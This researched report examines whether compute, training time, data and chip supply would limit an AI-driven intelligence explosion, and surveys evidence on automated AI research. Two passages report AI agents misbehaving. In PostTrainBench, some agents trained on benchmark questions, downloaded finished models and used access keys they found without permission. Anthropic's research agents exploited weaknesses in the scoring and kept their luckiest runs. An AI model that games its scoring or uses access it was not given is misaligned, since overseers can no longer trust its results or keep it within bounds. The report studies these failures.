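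A trial with random compute budgets would be the most direct test of how much research labour can achieve without more chips, but nobody seems to have published one. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates and said that more data was needed on whether compute would hold back an intelligence explosion. Outside researchers could run a small version of the trial, but testing whether the resulting algorithms also improve the largest models would take as much compute as a leading company uses for a full training run.

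## Estimates of how far compute limits research

Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work in a large model. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Other methods are more useful at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

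A sceptic can therefore accept that a company might have millions of brilliant automated researchers who never run out of ideas, and still expect the number of chips to limit progress. The researchers would have to test their ideas on the chips that a few thousand people use now, so most of them would spend their time waiting for a turn. Careful planning would get more out of each chip, but only up to a point. Each discovery would also take more experiments than the last, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. On fixed hardware, progress would speed up somewhat and then slow down.

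### What σ implies

How strong this objection is depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. Economists usually combine two such inputs with this formula, shown here with equal weights:

research input = (½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

C is experiment compute and L is labour, and both start at 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. Research input replaces E (research labour) in the growth equation, so doubling research input doubles the speed of progress if researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

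Suppose that labour rises tenfold, compute stays fixed and σ is 0.5. Both exponents are then −1:

research input = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8

More labour shrinks only the second term. Even with infinitely many researchers, the first term is still ½, so research input can at most double.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
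| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

A low σ is consistent with AI progress slowing dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers. With a σ of 0.5, research would be 5.5 times slower in that case, but ten times as many researchers would make it only 1.8 times faster.

The table also shows why small speedups reveal little about σ. The values in the first column are fairly close together, and those for a fourfold increase in labour are closer still, at 1.6 for a σ of 0.5, 2.0 for 1 and 2.25 for 2. Over that range, the weights matter as much as σ. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about an Anthropic model called Mythos. It uses a σ of 1 for increases of up to about thirtyfold, as Cotra does in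 interpreting evidence from AI companies. It raises labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45, so if researchers work four times as fast, software progress is about 2.15 times as fast. Overall progress is 1.75 times as fast, assuming two-thirds of it comes from algorithms.

Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the overall pace would take a 5.3-fold labour speedup with the central exponent, about 4-fold with the highest and 21-fold with the lowest.

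### Evidence from factories

Until 2025 nobody had estimated σ for AI research, so people borrowed values from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, unlimited labour could make research only about five times faster, and they thought a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson discusses their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and puts the economic estimates at about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speedup at between 2 and 100 times.

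Davidson gives good reasons not to rely on these figures. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automated research would change it by many powers of ten. The figures measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Most of the figures also cover short periods, and studies of longer periods find higher values. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. That is possible, but they would need to test the new methods.

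### One dataset with two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of how far compute limits research at AI companies. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, a total of fewer than 30 yearly observations.

Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years, and a company that can easily replace one input with the other will buy much more of whichever gets cheaper. A hundredfold fall in the relative price of compute leads a company to use ten times as much of it per researcher if σ is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much if σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu compared staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of compute to see how strongly the companies had responded to the price change.

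In the baseline version, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research budgets grew. If this estimate is right, labour can easily replace compute.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. It estimates how many of these a company can afford by dividing its research compute by its training compute. As training runs grew, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. The same growth in spending now suggests that companies were paying more for experiments because they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from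 zero, which would mean that additional labour achieves nothing without additional experiments.

So the answer depends on whether compute is counted in chips or in large experiments, and the data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes that each company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

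The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so much of the second version's close fit is automatic. That version explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, compared with 86% for the baseline. Epoch AI has since found that final training runs use only a small fraction of the compute that companies spend on research and development, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three unless the two sources count training differently. An error in the ratio would matter only if the true ratio had changed over time.

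The standard error also understates the uncertainty in the baseline estimate. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that labour and compute are complements. A σ of 0.89 would still allow a large acceleration, up to roughly 300-fold if labour and compute have equal weights. Their estimate using only data from 2020 onwards was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values above or below 1.

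### Do experiments get cheaper as software improves?

Whitfill and Wu also show mathematically that when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, software progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off such an acceleration. But fitting years of progress into months requires far less than accelerating without limit. At a σ of 0.83, a thousand times more labour would make research ten times faster before the limit had much effect.

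The proof also assumes that better software gives a company more automated researchers but no more experiments. Davidson objects that doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. If so, both inputs double together and the condition no longer depends on σ. Progress then accelerates whenever r is above 1, however badly labour substitutes for compute.

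This is the best argument against the compute objection, but it works only if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain useful. If researchers must always test ideas at close to the scale of their largest training runs, more efficient software doesn't help, because they would use the efficiency gains to make their largest models more capable and would then need to experiment on similarly capable models. A company could stop trying to build more capable models for a while and keep reducing the cost of models at the same capability, which would give it more automated researchers but not more intelligent ones.

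Davidson argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, software progress should already have slowed down. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. But the number at any one company need not have fallen if its research budget grew along with its training budget. A company whose largest run cost $1 million could run 500 tests at a thousandth of that scale for $500,000. If its largest run now costs $100 million, it can run the same number at the same relative scale for $50 million. Testing Davidson's argument would require knowing how many useful experiments the leading companies ran, which they don't publish.

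### What a low σ would imply about 2012

Experiment compute grew by roughly eight powers of ten in the 13 years after AlexNet, while the number of people working at the frontier grew by perhaps three or four powers of ten. Critics of low estimates of σ argue that, if σ were low, such uneven growth would have left one input almost useless.

The formula supports this. Suppose σ is 0.5 and labour has grown a thousandfold since 2012. If labour and compute matter equally today, compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than a thousandth of one percent. If they mattered equally in 2012 instead, compute is now so plentiful that doubling it would have just as little effect, and ten times as many researchers would make progress almost ten times as fast. Neither result is believable, because companies have paid heavily for both researchers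 and chips.

This is strong evidence against a σ of 0.5 when the second input is raw compute, but much weaker evidence against slightly higher values. If σ were 0.83 and the two inputs were equally important today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about 6%, which seems low but not absurd.

It is also weak if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has changed far less than compute, and may have fallen somewhat. Effective labour may have grown only about tenfold, after adjusting for duplicated work and the lower average ability of a larger workforce. With changes this small, both inputs would remain useful throughout even if σ were fairly low.

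Sensible budgeting would produce a rough balance between researchers and chips, with less labour hurting a lot and more labour helping only a little, though this may look like too convenient a coincidence. Companies choose how much of each to buy, and they have no reason to keep hiring people who would have no chips to run their experiments on. The balance would disappear as soon as automation multiplied one input a thousandfold.

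### Davidson's range for σ

Davidson settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1, mainly by considering what lower values would imply. At 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about five times faster than it does today. He finds a maximum speedup below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Such researchers could learn more from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make all software run faster and think of much better ideas, whereas a washing machine factory with unlimited staff has few comparable options.

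Researchers' intelligence might matter more than their number. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. The median answer was six times faster. These are only eight guesses, but a sixfold gain from better people using the same chips would be hard to reconcile with a fivefold limit.

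He also argues that research doesn't depend on any single kind of experiment. Progress could come from small tests, from better tools around an existing model, or from the data that models generate as they work. A shortage of compute would have to slow all of these to stop an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers could concentrate on whichever needed the fewest chips. That is a fair point about the first few months, but it is much less clear that the approach needing the fewest chips would lead all the way to superhuman AI.

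Davidson based his limits on conversations and judgement rather than measurement. With a thousand times more labour, his formula gives a speedup of 10 at one end of his range and 32 at the other, although he says that values within the range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. At that point, the speedups are 20 and 316. Both ends imply fast progress at first, but they lead to very different intelligence explosions.

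He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within one year without new hardware. Epoch AI's newsletter leans towards the view that compute bottlenecks are strong, but gives about a 15% chance to software progress of the same size.

### Chips for the final training run

Compute would still limit progress even if experiments needed little of it, because the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found also need larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, which could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion.

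Epoch AI suggests that gains from better training data and practice tasks may depend less on scale. It doubts that researchers could easily make up the rest with new algorithms, because people would probably have found such algorithms already. This argument is weaker when the workforce is thousands of times larger, although there may not be many such algorithms left to find.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues list compute for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A company with a fixed stock of chips can only give more compute to one of these uses by taking it from another.

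### How long training takes

A company with unlimited chips would still need about three months to train each leading model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

Its main argument is that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If an algorithm needs half the compute, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time. Suppose that software efficiency has to double five times before its pace of improvement doubles. The company then uses a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so that they keep up with the faster pace, and the acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The proportional delay is larger when the acceleration is faster. If the pace would otherwise double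 with every doubling of efficiency, it takes two doublings once retraining is included.

That calculation assumes companies gradually shorten their training runs as automation advances. Forethought's simulations instead start on the day AI takes over all the research, with training runs still long and software already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the number of months until software in the simulation improves without limit, a point real software would never reach.

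| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Starting with 100-day runs | Starting with 30-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the accelerating case from Chan and colleagues, the pace doubles about every two and a half doublings of software, which is between the second and third rows. With 100-day training runs, Forethought considers an explosion in less than ten months unlikely. So training time has little effect on whether an explosion happens, but it greatly affects whether one would take a few months or more than a year. Delays would be longest after a sudden jump to full automation, because the company would have had no time to shorten its runs beforehand.

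The simulations leave out improvements to the model a company already has, such as further training or better tools, which could speed up progress in the first months. But they also let training runs keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts is possible.

### Whether data would run out

Testing an idea doesn't use up data, since researchers can train every experimental model on the same text. A software explosion would also consist partly of AI learning more from the same amount of data. Forethought therefore expects the quality and relevance of data to be more of a problem than the quantity. Companies now improve their data largely by collecting the work of human experts, and they will need another way to do so once AI is better than those experts. AI also learned today's research methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but it will have nothing comparable to learn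 from when it invents a new method.

Both problems would slow progress down, but Forethought argues that they would slow every generation of AI by about the same proportion. If each step takes 50% longer than expected, later steps can still be shorter than earlier ones. Forethought thinks it unlikely that data would make an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. The argument depends on the proportion staying constant, and it could grow if high-quality data got harder to produce with each generation.

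Some sceptics think the main difficulty comes before AI matches human researchers. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), the news site Transformer quotes former GovAI researcher Tom Reed, who says AI needs more data to master AI research. A data shortage would delay an AI as good as a human researcher, but it isn't evidence about how quickly that AI could then build superhuman AI. The article also reports guesses that companies spend around 20% of their compute on generating data. Companies can therefore use compute to make up for missing data, but this leaves less compute for other work.

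### How soon more chips could arrive

Assuming fixed compute is a simplification, because a company with millions of capable researchers would want more chips for them. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 2026), Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. Expanding compute matters even more at a low σ, because the upper limit on research speed rises in proportion to compute.

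But supply can't respond that quickly. A new chip factory takes years to build, and an existing one takes months to turn silicon into finished chips. Those chips then need data centres with enough electricity and cooling.

The quickest way to add compute is to get chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting all the rest would have given it seven to ten times as much compute, while automation might multiply its research labour by thousands. Other companies would also want to keep their chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company could move its own chips from customers to research almost immediately, but it would lose revenue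 just when it wanted to buy more chips.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company's compute grew fourfold per year after full automation, as Anthropic's spending has, it would rise by about 40% in the first three months and double in six. With σ at 0.5, this would raise the upper limit on research speed from 2 to 2.8 after three months and to 4 after six.

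## Experiments that give AI systems research work

A shortage of chips would hold automated researchers back only if AI could do the research. No AI system can yet do the whole job. On November 20, 2026, METR published its latest measurements of how much of the job public models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that these abilities are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

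METR gave the models a large set of tasks that people had also attempted. The set included much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On tasks where a computer can check the answer, the best models now complete work that takes a person about a week, but they still do worse than people on work that needs judgement.

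### The length of task AI can complete

METR's main measure is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Tadepalli used time horizons to estimate progress in capability. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of this form:

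chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and s describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon completes 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It predicted that in under five years, AI agents would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week.

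Even people who follow these measurements closely expected less progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The best horizon had reached roughly 40 hours by November. On MirrorCode, a separate coding benchmark, METR found in April 2026 that agents could already do some tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines.

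Estimates of the best models' horizons are very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. The model also completed so many of the tasks that METR could learn little about its limits from the remaining failures. Before the November update, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks helps, but each attempt to time a person on a week-long task requires paying for a week of skilled work.

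The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. An error of that size would matter much less for forecasts, because at the present pace the horizon grows 2.3-fold in a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

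A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

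### Real work and judgement

An AI with a 40-hour horizon may still be unable to do a researcher's job for a week. The professionals who did METR's tasks started each one knowing nothing about the project, so METR compares them with new hires or freelancers. Someone who knew the code would often be faster. Most of the tasks also come with complete instructions and an automatic score, which research seldom has.

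OpenAI tested its agents on research tasks from its own staff. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, less than a tenth of the figure on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

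The difference is larger if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for comparable models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam's figures put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. But this measure is very sensitive to bad instructions. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible or left out something essential, even a perfect model could not reach 80%. The 46% result is therefore a better guide to what the agents can do.

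Hong (2026) describes a similar test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

METR's new judgement tasks are closer to the parts of research that people still do. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than what METR would need for its own work.

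Some technical problems are also still too hard for AI systems. Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, report that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks. Experienced researchers can solve these tasks in hours or days.

Developers train models on problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest problems to turn into benchmarks, so benchmarks probably overstate how fast AI is improving at other kinds of work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

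### Ten hours to train a model

After its initial training, a language model mostly continues text and often fails to answer questions in the required form. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called *post-training*. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this alone. Each agent got a small model that had not been post-trained, a benchmark to improve on, one high-end AI chip, internet access and ten hours. It had to find its own data and write its own training program. Pairing each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks gave 28 assignments.

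In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve another model's score on a programming benchmark. It found a dataset online, wrote code to remove examples that resembled the benchmark's questions, and began training on 203,000 examples. The training hit a time limit after almost six hours, so the agent started again with 20,000 examples. It then tracked down a missing file that kept the trained model from loading, and used the remaining time for another round of training. The model's score rose from 0% to 37%. Running the agent cost $4.62, and renting the chip would have cost up to $30.

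Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent overall. The table compares its results with those of the untreated models and the official versions, which the models' developers post-trained. Figures are percentages averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Untreated model | Untreated model shown a few examples | After the agent's training | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
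| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent closed about a third of the gap between the untreated models and the official ones. But showing an untreated model a few worked examples, with no training, closed a quarter of the gap. The agent's training clearly beat the examples only in the use of software tools.

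On narrow targets, models trained by AI agents sometimes outscore the developers' official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at using software tools, while Google's official version scores 67%. The agent had the advantage of working only on this benchmark, while Google was building a general assistant. But the agent had only ten chip-hours, and official post-training takes thousands. Because the study didn't test people with the same ten hours and one chip, it can't show whether agents or people are better researchers.

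Scores rose quickly, from an average of 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released two months later. Other teams have since improved the results by dividing the agent's work into explicit stages or giving it better ways to find and create data, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). That paper also generates large numbers of similar assignments so that developers can train models directly on this kind of research.

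Some agents cheated by training on the benchmark's own questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues had another AI check whether agents had used banned training data or swapped in a different model. They gave any run it caught the score of the original model, before the agent's training.

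### Nine agents on an open problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more direct comparison between AI and human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an unsolved problem from safety research, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much of the difference between the two models it recovered:

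gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels. A method scores 0 if the student only matches the teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The copies worked a total of 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 including compute, or $22 per agent-hour.

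The agents had advantages over the two people. If the people worked eight-hour days, the agents put in about seven times as many hours. The agents could also invent new methods, while the people tuned known ones, and they could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. The result still shows that a company can buy useful research labour by running more copies, at least on a problem with an automatic score, which counts against premise 3 of the sceptical argument. Because of the agents' advantages, it doesn't show that one agent is better than one researcher.

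The experiment also gave some evidence on whether copies think alike, which was one of Trammell's concerns. When the nine agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents kept exploring different ideas, improved faster and ended with a higher score. It would be much harder to think of a million different directions than nine.

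Not all the discoveries carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly. Another possible explanation is that small experiments are a poor guide to large models.

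The agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and worked out which AI had written each program and how often that AI was right. They also reran methods with different random settings and kept the luckiest results. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. Designing such measures is close to the task on which METR found none of the models' work useful.

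### Predicting which ideas will work

If AI could predict which experiments were worth running, it would need fewer chips. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this ability by giving models two research ideas with the same goal and asking which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The best general models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers.

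The researchers then trained a model on about 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with a tool that finds relevant papers. This system chose correctly 77% of the time. The researchers also tested human experts on the pairs about language processing, where the experts scored 48.9% and the system scored 64.4%. On unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen in training, the system scored 63.6%.

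The experts did no better than chance, so there is a lot of room to improve how experiments are chosen. If a lab had enough compute to test one idea from each pair, then at these rates the system would pick the better idea about 30% more often than the experts. That would save a useful amount of compute, but not nearly enough to make up for each automated researcher having a thousandth of the compute a human researcher has today.

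More recent work suggests that access to past results matters more than general ability. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 experiments, which averaged about 66 chip-hours each. When models could draw on earlier results from the same research setting, the best improvement they found with a fixed number of experiments was 15.8% larger. With results from other settings, it was 11.6% larger. Access to earlier results could help more than switching to a different model or letting the model think for longer. Leading AI companies have far more of these records than anyone outside, and automated researchers could read all of them.

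These methods have not yet been shown to work in everyday research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small, specially trained models could match or beat leading general-purpose models at predicting which research ideas would succeed, but it did not establish how much they would help a team looking for new ideas.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

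None of these experiments measures how much faster people work with AI. METR tested this in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. The labour speedup on these tasks was therefore about 0.84, while the programmers believed it was 1.25.

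The trial covered only early-2025 models and people working on code they already knew unusually well. But it showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason for caution about later surveys, including the reports of speedup from staff at AI companies. In May 2026, 349 technical workers told METR that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was that large.

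METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that data from a follow-up trial suggest newer models were materially speeding up programmers by early 2026. The true effect was probably larger than the raw data showed, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, to avoid the risk of having to work without it. Many also had several agents working on different tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured how much they got done. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for alternatives.

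AI also changes which tasks people choose. A programmer might spend an hour using AI to make a chart that would have taken two days by hand, and that nobody would have bothered to make without AI. The speedup on that task is large, but the benefit is small. METR therefore distinguishes between the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new ones, and the change in the value of the work.

Speed can also hide lower quality. In March 2026, METR reported that about half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, would have been rejected by the people who maintain the real projects. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only small corrections, because the agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as human programmers usually do. But someone would still have had to review the changes, and automatic scoring doesn't count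 that time.

### Parts of the job that the tests leave out

The fairest comparison between people and AI is the benchmark RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024), which gave both the same seven research problems and the same computers. With two hours for each problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Today's models are much more capable, so these scores no longer describe the best AI, but they show why a short test can be misleading about a long project.

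Even in RE-Bench, participants were given the problem to solve. Researchers at AI companies also have to decide what is worth working on, and a poor choice can waste months of work and a lot of compute. Testing this skill would require waiting for the projects to finish, and even then no one would know what the rejected projects might have achieved. Chan and colleagues describe the closest thing so far, an automated system that came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Acceptance at a workshop is a much lower standard than a discovery that improves the best models.

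The experiments are also tiny by the standards of the leading companies. PostTrainBench used one chip, and the largest model that Anthropic's agents trained had 4 billion parameters. Neither experiment could test whether AI can manage a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips for months, where a bad decision is very expensive and there may be no chance to repeat the run. Agents that can submit unlimited attempts for scoring may get much of their success from trial and error, which becomes unaffordable at that scale.

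OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that in September 2026 the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would do the whole job, by March 2028.

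## What has been observed inside AI companies

OpenAI's research intern can finish a well-defined task, but that doesn't show how much sooner the company's next model will be ready. Outsiders have had few ways to find out, because AI companies keep their unreleased models and most of their spending figures secret. In August 2026, Anthropic began letting METR examine some of its internal records, which produced the closest thing yet to a measurement of the progress speedup.

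### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

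The estimate covers only tasks that someone can define clearly and grade. METR said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

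Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's newer, unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that these models don't fit a conclusion someone could draw from the public models alone, that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and then returned to its old pace. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

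### How far off the estimate could be

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, because such an index has no natural unit. If the step from 150 to 160 points represents a smaller gain in ability than the step from 140 to 150, a steady rise in ability will look like an acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

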